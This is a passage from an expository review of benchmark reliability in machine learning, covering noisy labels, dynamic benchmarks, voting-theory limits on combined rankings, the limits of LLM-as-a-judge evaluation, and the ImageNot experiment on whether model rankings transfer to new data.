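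Collecting three labels per item multiplies the expected lead per item by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is always below 1.5. Tripling the number of items multiplies the ratio of the lead to the random noise by √3, or about 1.73, so the extra items help more than the cleaner labels.

The table's example uses 600 labels, each with an 80% chance of being correct, and classifiers that are right on 80% and 85% of items. The probabilities are normal approximations, and a tie counts as a failure.

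| Labels per item | Items | Accuracy of the majority label | Expected lead of the better classifier, in items | Typical random variation, in items | Probability that the better classifier wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 80% | 18.0 | 13.2 | 91% |
| 3 | 200 | 90% | 7.9 | 7.6 | 84% |
| 5 | 120 | 94% | 5.3 | 5.9 | 79% |

A comparison based on Hoeffding's inequality supports the same conclusion but doesn't prove it, because the inequality gives only upper limits on the probability of picking the wrong classifier, and one limit might be looser than the other. Dorner and Hardt therefore used Cramér's theorem, which gives the exact rate at which the probability of a rare failure falls as the sample grows. Let *x* be the probability that an item favours the better classifier, *y* the probability that it favours the worse one, and *z* the probability that it favours neither. Each further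 item multiplies the limit on the probability of failure by 2√(*xy*) + *z*. In the example, another 1,000 labels reduce this limit to 21% of its previous value with one label per item, and to 40% with three.

The sharper limits also make it possible to compare more models on one test set. Dorner and Hardt give a case with 1,500 examples with one label each, where labels are correct 75% of the time and the best model is ten points ahead of the rest. These limits guarantee a reliable winner among more than 17 models, while Hoeffding's inequality gives no guarantee even for two.

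Their theorem covers only budgets above some unspecified size. They conjecture that it holds for all budgets, and found no meaningful exception in almost five billion parameter combinations they checked.

### When several labels are better

The theorem allows the classifiers' errors to be correlated with the label errors, but the labels must be at least as accurate on items that only the better classifier gets right as on items that only the worse one gets right. This condition can fail if the worse classifier was trained on the test set and learned its label errors.

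Suppose that in the same example, labels are correct 70% of the time on items that only the better classifier gets right, and 90% of the time on items that only the worse one gets right. With one label per item, the worse classifier has the higher expected score, and a larger test set makes this wrong result more certain. With seven labels per item, the better classifier has the higher expected score. Contamination can therefore reverse the advice. But among the cases Dorner and Hardt checked in which the labels favoured the worse classifier, one label per item still did better in two thirds.

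When items differ in difficulty, a related condition is that majority voting must not work especially badly on the items that only the worse classifier gets right. If it did, that classifier's advantage on those items would be weaker, and voting would be more useful for comparing the two classifiers.

The theorem also assumes that new items cost nothing apart from their labels. This is reasonable for photographs from the web but not for examination questions that a specialist has to write. The theorem applies only to tasks with two possible answers, while many language model benchmarks offer four options or accept free text. Dorner and Hardt call the extension to several classes an open problem. They recommend collecting several labels for each item in a small initial sample, so that designers can find ambiguous instructions before paying for the full test set.

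Single labels are also the wrong choice for measuring a classifier's true accuracy. In the example, the classifiers with true accuracies of 85% and 80% would score about 71% and 68% against single labels. These scores put the classifiers in the right order but are about 14 and 12 percentage points too low.

### Benchmarks that collect a model's errors

Designers can keep changing a test set instead of protecting a fixed one. In a dynamic benchmark, annotators look for examples that fool the current model, developers train a new model on the enlarged dataset, and the process repeats. Supporters hope that this will cover cases that ordinary data collection misses and produce steadily better models. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) asked whether the process guarantees steady improvement.

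In their model, developers receive a data distribution in each round and find a classifier whose error on it is at most ε. Annotators then supply the distribution of all items on which that classifier fails. The next round's data mix the original distribution with the errors collected so far. At the end, the classifiers vote on each answer. A perfect classifier exists, so the error could in principle reach zero.

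If developers could fit the data perfectly, three rounds would be enough. No classifier would repeat an earlier one's mistake, so at least two of the three would be right on every item.

Three rounds still help when the classifiers fit their data imperfectly. Suppose each classifier fails on at most ε = 1% of its data, the original data represent the whole population, and each mixture gives its parts equal weight. The first classifier then fails on at most 1% of all items. Its errors make up half of the second classifier's data, so the second can fail on at most 2% of them without exceeding its 1% limit. Both therefore fail on at most 0.02% of all items. The same reasoning gives 0.03% for the first and third classifiers and 0.06% for the second and third. The vote is wrong only if at least two classifiers fail, which happens on at most 0.11% of items. In general, the error after three rounds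 is of order ε².

Shirali and colleagues proved that when the family of possible classifiers is rich enough, the error can stay at or above ε²/8 no matter how many rounds follow. Reweighting the data or the votes doesn't remove this limit.

The model can forget what it learned in earlier rounds, because each new set of errors leaves less weight for the old ones. After 99 sets of errors, a mixture with equal weights has 100 parts, including the original data. A new classifier could misclassify every example in one part and still meet the developers' target with an error of only 1%.

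The theorem shows only that a bad sequence of classifiers can occur. To see what happens in practice, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process 100 times on CIFAR-10 and 50 times on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. They kept only the examples that an initial model had classified correctly, so that zero error was attainable, but the vote's error levelled off above zero on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, runs that began badly tended to stay bad. The simulations used small models, with computed errors in place of human annotators, so they support the mechanism but don't show how soon a real benchmark would stall.

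Wrong labels do more harm in a dynamic benchmark than in a comparison of two fixed classifiers, because annotators select the items on which the model and the label disagree. Suppose 5% of items have random labels and a classifier answers all the others correctly. Every apparent error is then a randomly labelled item, so if the next dataset is half original data and half errors, 52.5% of it will have random labels. Shirali and colleagues proved that such items can make up a substantial share of the data for a number of rounds if their frequency exceeds the developers' error rate.

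### A hierarchical design

Shirali and colleagues also studied a design in which one dynamic benchmark contains others. Developers and annotators first run a three-round benchmark and combine its classifiers by vote. Annotators then collect the errors of this combined classifier, and a second three-round benchmark starts from a mixture of these errors and the original data. After a third such benchmark, the three combined classifiers vote on the final answer.

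This reduces the guaranteed error from order ε² to order ε³. If ε is 1%, the error falls from one in 10,000 to one in a million, ignoring constants. A matching lower bound of ε³/2 rules out order ε⁴, which the second layer would have achieved if it had squared the error again.

The design makes the process longer and more complicated. It needs nine classifiers instead of three, and its parts cannot run at the same time because separate groups of annotators might find the same weaknesses. A third layer would require 27 rounds, and Shirali and colleagues knew of no real study that had gone beyond 20.

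Real dynamic benchmarks violate the theory's optimistic assumptions. Annotators find only some of a model's errors, often unusual ones, developers may not reach the same low error in every round, and a perfect classifier may not exist. These problems strengthen the negative result, which holds even under ideal conditions, but weaken the promise of the hierarchical design. The theory measures a benchmark by the accuracy of the models it produces, and does not establish whether a changing test set ranks released models fairly.

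### Model outputs in later training data

In dynamic benchmarks, one model influences the next model's data by design. On the web, the same happens unplanned when people publish model-generated text and images that developers later collect for training. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studied how this affects biases in a dataset.

Suppose 60% of the cooks in a set of labelled photographs are women, and the photographs give no clue to a cook's gender. A model that always chooses the most likely label will label every cook a woman. If each round adds as many labels from the model as there were original ones, the share of cooks labelled as women rises to 80%, then 87%, then 90%. A model that instead chooses "woman" 60% of the time keeps the share near 60%. Its output resembles the data it learned from, as with a performatively stable model, but any bias already in the data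 also persists.

Taori and Hashimoto found that models amplified biases less when their outputs behaved more like samples from the training data. Their experiments covered image classification, the labelling of people's roles in pictures, and language generation. They also proposed a way to make unstable systems more stable.

Their study measures bias, not benchmark rankings. However, feedback loops also undermine the separation between training and test data. If people publish a model's answers to benchmark questions, a later model may train on the questions and answers without its developer downloading the test set. The holdout guarantee would then fail even if the developer had never looked at a score.

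## Mathematical results on combined rankings and on models that grade models

Publishers of multi-task benchmarks use different rules to combine results from each task into one ranking. BigBench, a large collection of language tasks, ranks models by their average accuracy. HELM, a benchmark from Stanford, compares every pair of models on every task and ranks models by win rate, the share of comparisons each one wins.

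In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) use voting theory to study rules for combining results from several tasks into one ranking, treating the tasks as voters and the models as candidates. Cardinal benchmarks average the models' scores, while ordinal benchmarks use only the order of the models on each task. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) had already applied voting theory to benchmarks and examined whether a good result on one task can compensate for a bad one on another, as anyone who ranks models by an average assumes.

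### A third model reverses the first two

Suppose model A beats model B on three tasks and B beats A on the other two, so A leads. Then we add a weaker model, C. The first three tasks rank the models A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. The table counts the tasks on which each model beats each opponent.

| Model | Wins over A | Wins over B | Wins over C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 3 | 6 |
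| B | 2 | – | 5 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |

B now leads with a win rate of 70% to A's 60%, although neither model changed and A still beats B on three of the five tasks. The order flips because B beats C on all five tasks while A beats C on only three, and the win rate counts a win over C as much as a win over A or B. The company that makes B could therefore move it into first place by submitting C.

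In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every voting rule of this kind has some such defect. In Zhang and Hardt's version for benchmarks, there are at least three tasks and three models, and no rule that uses only the tasks' rankings can satisfy all of these conditions:

- No single task decides the order of every pair of models.
- If every task ranks one model above another, so does the combined ranking.
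- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- The rule produces a ranking for every possible combination of task rankings.

The win rate always satisfies the first two conditions, but the example shows that it violates the third. A benchmark could instead order each pair of models by which one wins on a majority of tasks. Model A would then stay ahead of model B whatever other models were included. But majorities can form a cycle. In a nine-task example from Zhang and Hardt, the first model beats the second on six tasks, the second beats the third on seven, and the third beats the first on five, so no ranking agrees with all three majorities.

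Arrow's theorem does not show how often such circles occur on real benchmarks. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) highlights a 1966 result by the economist Amartya Sen, which gives a condition under which majorities always produce a consistent ranking. With an odd number of tasks and no ties, the ranking is consistent if every group of three models contains one that never comes first within the group, one that never comes second, or one that never comes last. The example with A, B and C meets this condition because C never comes first, and the majorities give the order A, B, C. The nine-task example does not meet it, because each model comes first, second and last on some task.

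Sen's condition gives up Arrow's fourth requirement, since it excludes some combinations of task rankings. It is hard to satisfy on a large benchmark because it must hold for every group of three models. The version of HELM that Zhang and Hardt tested has 67 models, which form 47,905 such groups. Majorities can still be consistent when some groups violate the condition, but this is not guaranteed.

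Another response is to leave some pairs of models unranked. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) criticises benchmark designers for aiming at a single complete ranking despite Arrow's theorem. The strictest partial ranking would place one model above another only if it wins on every task. In the example, this would put B above C and leave A unranked against both. A user who has to choose between A and B would learn only that the better model depends on the task.

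### Averages and the weight of each task

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to cardinal benchmarks, which average scores. Adding C cannot change the average of A or B, so these benchmarks avoid the problem in the example. Their rankings depend instead on how widely scores vary on each task.

In an example with two yes-or-no tasks, model A scores 80% on the first and 60% on the second, while model B scores 70% and 68%. A leads with an average of 70% against 69%. If someone replaces half of the first task's labels with random ones, the expected scores on that task move halfway towards 50%, to 65% for A and 60% for B. B then has the higher average, 64% against 62.5%, although each task still ranks the two models as before.

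Zhang and Hardt regard this noise as an irrelevant change because it preserves the order of the models on every task. A defender of averages could object that the change matters, since halving the score differences on a task has the same effect on the ranking as halving the task's weight. The benchmark's designer may have had a reason for the original weights. But equal weights do not give tasks equal influence on the ranking. A task with scores from 20% to 80% will affect it far more than one with scores from 70% to 72%, regardless of which task matters more to users.

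### Measuring diversity and sensitivity

To find out how serious these problems are in practice, Zhang and Hardt defined two measures. Diversity is the degree to which tasks disagree about the order of the models. For *n* tasks and *m* models, it is

W = 1 − 12Σ / [*n*²(*m*³ − *m*)].

A model's rank sum is the total of its ranks over all tasks, and Σ is the sum of the squared differences between the models' rank sums and their average. W is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically, and close to 1 if the rankings are random. In the example with five tasks, the rank sums of A, B and C are 9, 8 and 13, and their average is 10, so Σ is 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 and W is 0.72.

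Sensitivity is the most that irrelevant changes can alter the combined ranking. For ordinal benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt kept the top fifth of the models and searched for the set of weaker models whose inclusion would most change the order of that top fifth. For cardinal benchmarks, they searched for the amounts of label noise that would change the ranking most. They measured the effect by the share of model pairs that switch order and by the largest move of any one model, as a fraction of the largest possible move. Their search algorithms may miss the worst case, so the true sensitivity may be higher.

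Zhang and Hardt tested seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks. The table gives results for three of the cardinal ones. GLUE is a collection of language tasks, and SuperGLUE is its harder successor. OpenLLM is a leaderboard for openly available models, and they used its top 100.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Diversity | Pairs that change order | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 8 | 28 | 0.13 | 12% | 9 places |
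| GLUE | 9 | 87 | 0.16 | 11% | 62 places |
| OpenLLM | 6 | 100 | 0.82 | 54% | 85 places |

Across the cardinal benchmarks, diversity correlated at 0.96 with the share of reversed pairs and at 0.77 with the largest move in the ranking. For the ordinal benchmarks, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50. More than half of the ordinal benchmarks had a model that moved at least half of the possible distance in the ranking. On one benchmark for the aesthetics of generated images, adding weaker models reversed 40% of the pairs among the top models. Zhang and Hardt conclude that designers have to give up stability to gain diversity. They compared the real benchmarks with two artificial ones, a single task copied 100 times and a set of tasks with random scores. No real benchmark offered a clearly better trade-off between diversity and stability than the straight line between these two extremes.

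The correlation of 0.96 is less surprising than it looks. In the main test, the noise could leave as little as about 1% of a task's labels intact. Noise that strong nearly removes the task, so the search could make the combined ranking resemble that of any one task. If the tasks disagree strongly, at least one must be far from the combined ranking, which makes high sensitivity almost unavoidable. Milder noise still had a large effect. When every task kept at least 10% of its labels, the largest move ranged from 18% to 71% of the possible distance on the real benchmarks. When every task kept at least half, 13% of the pairs on OpenLLM changed order and one model moved about 45 places.

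Weaker models cannot isolate a task in this way, so the ordinal results are better evidence of a real trade-off. But they are less precise, because some models had no score on some tasks and Zhang and Hardt had to estimate the missing values to measure diversity. The trade-off is a pattern in 18 benchmarks, and no theorem rules out a benchmark that is both diverse and stable.

A benchmark can have high diversity even if its tasks don't measure different abilities. Chance can reorder models with nearly equal scores, and unequal preparation may add to the disagreement, since identical fine-tuning brings the rankings from different benchmarks closer together. As a check, Zhang and Hardt divided ImageNet's classes at random into 20 groups and treated each group as a task. Of all the cardinal benchmarks, only the copied task was more stable than this one. Designers can run the same tests with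 *BenchBench* (2024), a software package from Social Foundations of Computation that calculates both measures.

### When a model grades other models

Ranking rules need scored answers, and scoring is expensive for open questions, which have no answer key. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed asking a strong language model to choose the better of two answers or to mark a single answer. Such judges have known biases. They favour their own output, tend to prefer longer answers and answers with lists, whatever the quality, and can choose differently when the order of the options changes.

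Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, examined how these biases affect rankings. The judge bias for a model is the share of all its answers that are wrong but accepted by the judge, minus the share that are right but rejected. This bias can change the ranking only if it differs between models, for instance if it grows or shrinks with their quality.

In the worst case, the judge reverses the ranking completely. Suppose a judge answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, the evaluator uses its answers as the answer key, and better models are right wherever the judge is right. A model with a true accuracy of 80% differs from the key only on the 10% of questions where it is right and the judge is wrong, so it scores 90%. A model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 80%, and a perfect model scores 70%.

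Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4, which answers 84% of MMLU correctly, to grade Claude Sonnet and several hypothetical versions of it with some of its mistakes corrected. GPT-4's answers badly distorted the ranking. Llama 3 70B, which has an accuracy of 79%, also badly distorted the ranking of the ten models that led HELM's MMLU leaderboard in July 2024. By contrast, a simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time but made its mistakes at random preserved the MMLU ranking almost perfectly. This fits Dorner and Hardt's earlier result that noisy labels can still identify the better classifier. A judge's mistakes distort a ranking more when they are related to the mistakes of the models it grades.

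High agreement with human graders is therefore only weak evidence that a judge ranks models correctly. If a judge agrees with them on 85% of answers, the figure for MT-Bench, a benchmark of open questions, its scores could be biased by up to 15 points in either direction. Without further assumptions, the evaluator can be sure of the order of two models only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points. To separate models two points apart, the evaluator would need a judge that agrees with human graders on more than 99% of each model's answers.

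### Correcting the judge with a few human labels

An evaluator can measure the judge's bias on a small sample and subtract it. For example, a judge accepts 86% of 100,000 answers from a model. The evaluator also has 1,000 other answers graded by both the judge and people. The judge accepts 85% of these, and the people accept 80%. The judge's acceptance rate is therefore about five points too high, and the corrected estimate is 81%.

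This method is called prediction-powered inference. Let *s* be 1 if an answer is truly right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *j* be the judge's verdict on the same scale. The estimate is

average of *j* over the *N* answers that only the judge graded + average of (*s* − *j*) over the *n* answers that both graded.

It is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the second average has the judge's bias as its expected value, with the sign reversed. But a bad judge adds noise, so the evaluator multiplies every *j* by a weight λ and chooses the λ that minimises the variance. With an unlimited number of cheap verdicts, the remaining variance is

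Var(*s*)(1 − ρ²)/*n*,

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdict and the truth. Human labels alone would give Var(*s*)/*n*. The judge therefore makes each human label worth 1/(1 − ρ²) labels. A correlation of 0.5 makes 1,000 labels worth 1,333, and a tenfold gain requires a correlation of about 0.95.

Dorner and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method can do better using only the judge's yes-or-no verdicts and a random sample of human labels. More verdicts from the judge cannot overcome this limit, because the remaining uncertainty comes from measuring the judge's errors on the small human sample.

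### The factor of two

The main theorem assumes that the judge agrees with the truth at a rate between 0.5 and *b*, the model's true score. For yes-or-no questions, this means that the judge is no more accurate than the model. For other tasks, the assumption reasonably describes a judge that is no better than the model if grading an answer is about as hard as producing one. Under this assumption, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at most double the value of the human labels.

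The bound follows from dividing the model's answers into four groups. The percentages are an example.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | *u* (68%) | *v* (12%) |
| Answer is wrong | *w* (10%) | *x* (10%) |

The model's score *b* is *u* + *v*, and the judge agrees with the truth at a rate of *u* + *x*. This rate is at most *b*, so *x* ≤ *v*, which means that at least half of the answers the judge rejects are right. The judge also agrees with the truth at least half the time, so *u* + *x* ≥ *v* + *w*. Since *x* ≤ *v*, it follows that *u* ≥ *w*, so at least half of the accepted answers are right too.

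Some variance in *s* remains after the evaluator learns the judge's verdict. Among accepted answers, a share *u*/(*u* + *w*) is right, so they contribute *uw*/(*u* + *w*) to this variance. That contribution is at least *w*/2 because *u* ≥ *w*. Rejected answers likewise contribute *vx*/(*v* + *x*), which is at least *x*/2. The total is therefore at least (*w* + *x*)/2 = (1 − *b*)/2, half the model's error rate.

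Before the verdict, the variance of *s* was *b*(1 − *b*). The share that remains is 1 − ρ², so

1 − ρ² ≥ [(1 − *b*)/2] / [*b*(1 − *b*)] = 1/(2*b*).

The value of each human label therefore rises by a factor of at most 2*b*, which is never more than 2.

For a model that is right 80% of the time, 1,000 human labels combined with unlimited judge verdicts give an estimate at most as precise as 1,600 human labels alone would. The standard error falls from 1.26 percentage points to 1.0 at best. In the table's example, the judge agrees with the truth on 78% of answers, but 1,000 labels are equivalent to only about 1,130. If the model is right on every yes-or-no question that the judge gets right, as in the reversed ranking, 1,000 labels are never equivalent to more than 1,125. An evaluator whose judge meets the theorem's assumption always needs at least 500 human labels to match the precision of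 1,000.

Higher agreement doesn't guarantee a larger reduction in the number of human labels needed. If a model's true score is 90%, a judge that ignores the answers and accepts a random 90% of them agrees with the truth on 82% of answers and has zero bias on average. But its verdicts carry no information about which answers are correct, so the evaluator would need as many human labels as without the judge.

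The theorem applies to any cheap grader, including crowdworkers. It also treats each model separately, while a ranking needs only the differences between models. An evaluator can reduce the error in a comparison by choosing λ for that pair of models. But a model may then have a different estimated score in each comparison, and Dorner and colleagues warn that the comparisons may not form a consistent ranking, as can happen with majority voting.

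### Savings with real judges

Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible saving for several combinations of judge and model. On MMLU, the saving was less than a factor of two, often far less, except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 replaced expert graders, the factor came close to two for some of the six models but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, it stayed below two even when the strongest model in the comparison judged the weakest.

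They then had the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, output the probability it assigned to the evaluated model's answer on MMLU instead of a yes or no. This increased the savings. The savings factor slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which is about five points less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which is more accurate than the judge. The proof for verdicts given as probabilities covers only prediction-powered inference, not every unbiased method.

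A judge that is weaker overall could still be stronger in some subjects, so an evaluator might save more by correcting its judgments separately for each subject. When GPT-4 judged the stronger Claude or Llama 3.1 405B, the savings factor stayed below two in all 57 MMLU subjects. When Claude judged the weaker GPT-4, the factor exceeded two in six subjects. The models are from 2024 or earlier, so the exact savings may differ for newer ones, though the theorem does not depend on the models' age.

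### Ways past the limit

The theorem covers only unbiased methods. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) accept some bias in return for less random variation. They estimate the model's failure rate together with the share of real failures the judge detects and the share of good answers it wrongly flags. They use a small sample of human labels to set a plausible range for each of these rates, and reject any solution outside those ranges.

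The basic version lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all answers alike. A version that analyses answers separately by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. If all the error were random, a 30% reduction would have the same effect as adding about 43% more labels. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. However, the default ranges have only a 75% probability of covering the true rate, and a range that misses it can bias the estimate. A bias that favours one of two close models can put them in the wrong order.

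A judge can save more human labels when checking an answer is easier than producing it, because the judge may then be right more often than the model. Dorner and colleagues extended their theorem to this case. If the judge's error rate is a fraction *f* of the model's, the number of human labels needed falls by at most a factor of 2/*f*. For a model that fails on 10% of tasks and a judge that is wrong about 2% of the answers, that factor is ten. A program that checks formal proofs without error would need no human labels. The larger saving is also possible for the cheaper models that companies use to save money, since a leading model can judge them and is stronger than they are.

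Some researchers try to create this advantage by giving judges tools. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that run code, inspect files or look up sources before they decide. If an agent reports that it has repaired a program, a judge with tools can run the program instead of relying on the report. This can raise the judge's agreement above the model's score, in which case the factor of two no longer applies. But in the survey's comparison of five such judges on three benchmarks, the gains were uneven. These benchmarks mostly test whether a judge picks the preferred answer, so they may undervalue the ability to find evidence.

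Evaluators still need human labels to establish how accurate such a judge is on a new model. For example, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a 2026 paper that calls for deterministic checks on self-improving agents, acknowledges that people scored only 15 of the 54 code directories in its test of code quality. A model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39, so most of the reported agreement is between two models.

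## Retraining experiments on whether rankings carry over to new data

Hardt's thesis that benchmarks produce reliable rankings but unreliable scores rests mainly on experiments with image classifiers. In the simplest ones, researchers collected new test images and ran existing models on them. A later, more demanding experiment also replaced the training images, so every model had to be retrained from scratch.

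### Remade test sets

Benjamin Recht and three colleagues wanted to know how much years of tuning to the same public test sets had inflated reported accuracies. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), they built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed.

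Recht and colleagues concluded that the models lost accuracy because the new images were slightly harder. If the models had overfit to the old test sets, the newest ones should have lost the most accuracy, because they build on the most test results, but they lost less than the older ones.

The size of the drop also depended on how the researchers chose the images. One version of the new ImageNet test set contained only pictures that at least 70% of the people who checked them had judged to show the named object. On this version, the 13 leading models lost between 0.5 and 1.0 points of top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five guesses, and none moved by more than one place in the ranking. Top-5 accuracy tends to fall less than accuracy on a single guess, so the metric explains part of the contrast with the larger drops. Accuracy therefore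 depends partly on how strictly the designers filtered the images, which few readers of a leaderboard know.

According to *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, 2,916 of ImageNet's 50,000 test images, or about 6%, have the wrong label, and removing or correcting these labels does not change the ranking of models.

Rankings are less reliable among the best models. For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Lucas Beyer and colleagues collected new labels for the test images, allowing several correct labels per image. Accuracy on the old labels predicted accuracy on the new ones well among the weaker half of the models they tested, but less well among the stronger half. Several models' predictions agreed with the new labels more often than ImageNet's original labels did. Further gains on the old labels may therefore come from learning the original annotators' habits and mistakes rather than from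 recognising objects better.

### From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, while ImageNet has a thousand classes of much more detailed photographs. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt writes that developers nevertheless searched for promising architectures on CIFAR-10 and then scaled them up to ImageNet. An architecture is the design of a neural network before training sets its parameters, such as the number of layers and how they connect.

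In 2019 Simon Kornblith and colleagues tested 16 ImageNet-trained networks on other image classification tasks, including CIFAR-10, and found that they ranked in almost the same order as on ImageNet. But the ranking might have carried over because all the networks had trained on ImageNet first, and a field organised around a different dataset might have preferred other architectures.

### How ImageNot was made

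ImageNot grew out of an earlier attempt to recreate ImageNet, described in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (Shirali and Hardt, 2023). Shirali and Hardt searched LAION, a huge public collection of captioned web images, for ImageNet's classes and selected pictures by their captions alone. The pictures within a class were far more varied than in ImageNet, and models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on them.

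In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) used the same kind of search but chose different classes. They took their images from LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion images. They began with the nouns in WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy, and kept those that appeared in LAION's captions. They then removed nouns that overlapped with an ImageNet class, had too few pictures, or were likely to lead to pornographic images. They also excluded captions that mentioned more than one class.

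The language model RoBERTa then compared each caption with the dictionary definition of the noun. The 1,000 nouns whose captions matched best on average became the classes, and each class kept the 1,000 pictures with the best-matching captions. Since RoBERTa works only with text and was never trained on ImageNet, it could not bias the selection towards pictures that looked like ImageNet's. LAION's creators had filtered their collection with CLIP, which did carry some information about ImageNet, but Salaudeen and Hardt argue that the collection is too large for this to matter.

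Nobody checked whether the pictures selected for ImageNot showed what their captions named, so many labels are wrong. ImageNet's creators used human checkers and measured an average label precision of 99.7% in a sample of 80 categories. ImageNet also includes many closely related classes, such as dog breeds, while ImageNot's classes are arbitrary and mostly unrelated.

### The ranking on ImageNot

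Salaudeen and Hardt chose six architectures that had been milestones on ImageNet, beginning with AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012. They took the ImageNet accuracies from publicly available trained models and trained each architecture on ImageNot from random starting parameters.

The researchers knew which ranking to expect and could have adjusted the training, even unconsciously, until that ranking appeared, so they set rules in advance. They could tune only the learning rate, its schedule and the weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. Every architecture got the same list of settings and the same number of training runs. They could extend the list only if a model failed to train at all.

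The six models ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. From best to worst, they were EfficientNet-V2-L, ConvNeXt-L, ResNet152, DenseNet161, VGG19 and AlexNet. A random order would match one time in 720. The order doesn't simply follow age, since DenseNet161 is newer than ResNet152, and ConvNeXt-L is newer than EfficientNet-V2-L. But the models in each pair have very similar accuracies on ImageNet, so another training run might swap them. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained the architectures from scratch on CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt-L scored slightly higher than EfficientNet-V2-L, although the difference was within the margin of error.

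The scores did not carry over to ImageNot. The best model reached about 85% on ImageNet and about 50% on ImageNot, where random guessing would give 0.1%. Each additional point on ImageNet corresponded to 0.46 points on ImageNot, but a straight line with this slope explained 98% of the variation in the ImageNot scores. Each architecture's improvement relative to AlexNet was also roughly the same on both datasets.

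Dorner and Hardt's work on single noisy labels implies that random label errors can lower scores in this way without changing the ranking. Such errors can also preserve relative improvements. If 40% of test labels are random, a model that is right on 85% of images will score about 51%, and one that is right on 57% will score about 34%. Both lose two fifths of their score, so the better model still scores about 1.5 times as high. Label errors can't explain the whole result, since the ImageNot models also trained on noisy labels.

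Salaudeen and Hardt also altered the test images in 17 ways, such as blurring, cropping and rotating them. Averaged over these changes, every model's accuracy fell and the ranking stayed the same.

### What the experiment isolates

Recht and colleagues changed only the test images, so the models kept any advantage they had gained from training on ImageNet. On ImageNot, every architecture learned from the same new training set with the same tuning budget, so neither better training data nor more tuning can explain why one architecture beat another. The limited tuning may still have hurt some architectures more than others, because the rules excluded common techniques such as training on altered copies of the images.

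ImageNot differs from ImageNet in its classes, source and labels. If the model ranking had changed, it would have been impossible to tell which difference was responsible. Because the ranking stayed the same, either none of these differences affects it much or, less likely, their effects cancelled out.

The two datasets are still similar, since both consist of web pictures sorted by English nouns into 1,000 classes, with one label per picture. X-rays or satellite images would have been a harder test. *LOVM* (2023), which compares ways of choosing a vision model for a particular dataset, gives a reason for caution because ImageNet rank failed to capture how the order of the models changed between datasets. The order varied more on tasks other than classification and on images that were not natural photographs.

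Salaudeen and Hardt suggest that ImageNot could have led researchers to the same improvements if it had been the benchmark of the 2010s. But their evidence covers only architectures that had already succeeded on ImageNet. Researchers abandoned other ideas because of poor results on ImageNet, and some of these might have done well on ImageNot. Progress would also have been harder to detect, because differences between models are only 0.46 times as large on ImageNot as on ImageNet, and telling two models apart would have taken almost five times as many test images.

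Researchers can't repeat this experiment with today's leading language models, because retraining them costs too much and companies keep much of the training process secret. Even with an unlimited budget, the experiment wouldn't be equivalent, because companies compete partly by choosing better training data. Retraining their models on a common dataset would compare their architectures and training methods instead of the products people use. Hardt's cheaper substitute is to give every released model the same fine-tuning, but this can't undo differences in their earlier training.

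### From a score to an ability

Datasets can also produce the same ranking because they share a flaw. Image classifiers, for example, partly rely on backgrounds. If cows usually stand on grass in web photographs, a model that is better at recognising grass will have an advantage on many datasets collected from the web, even if it is no better at recognising cows.

Psychologists face the same problem when they interpret intelligence tests. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, the philosophers Timo Freiesleben and Sebastian Zezulka apply their approach, called validity theory, to machine learning. They write an inference from a benchmark as

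*M(F)* ∧ *A* → *I*,

where *M(F)* stands for the scores of a set of models *F*, *A* for additional assumptions, and *I* for the conclusion. Researchers should state the conclusion they want, list the assumptions it needs, collect evidence for and against each, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. On this view, validity belongs to the interpretation of a score. The same benchmark can support one claim and fail to support another.

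Researchers need three inferences to conclude from ImageNet scores that models have become better at image classification in general. The table summarises how Freiesleben and Zezulka assess these inferences.

| Inference | What it claims | Main assumptions | Evidence for ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The score holds for new images of the same kind | Test data independent of the models, randomly drawn and numerous | Good, though reuse of the test set remains a concern |
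| Extrapolation | The score holds on other image datasets | Similar results with other data, classes and metrics | Poor for scores, good for rankings |
| Conceptualization | The score reflects image classification in general | Classes, images and metric represent the task | Plausible within limits |

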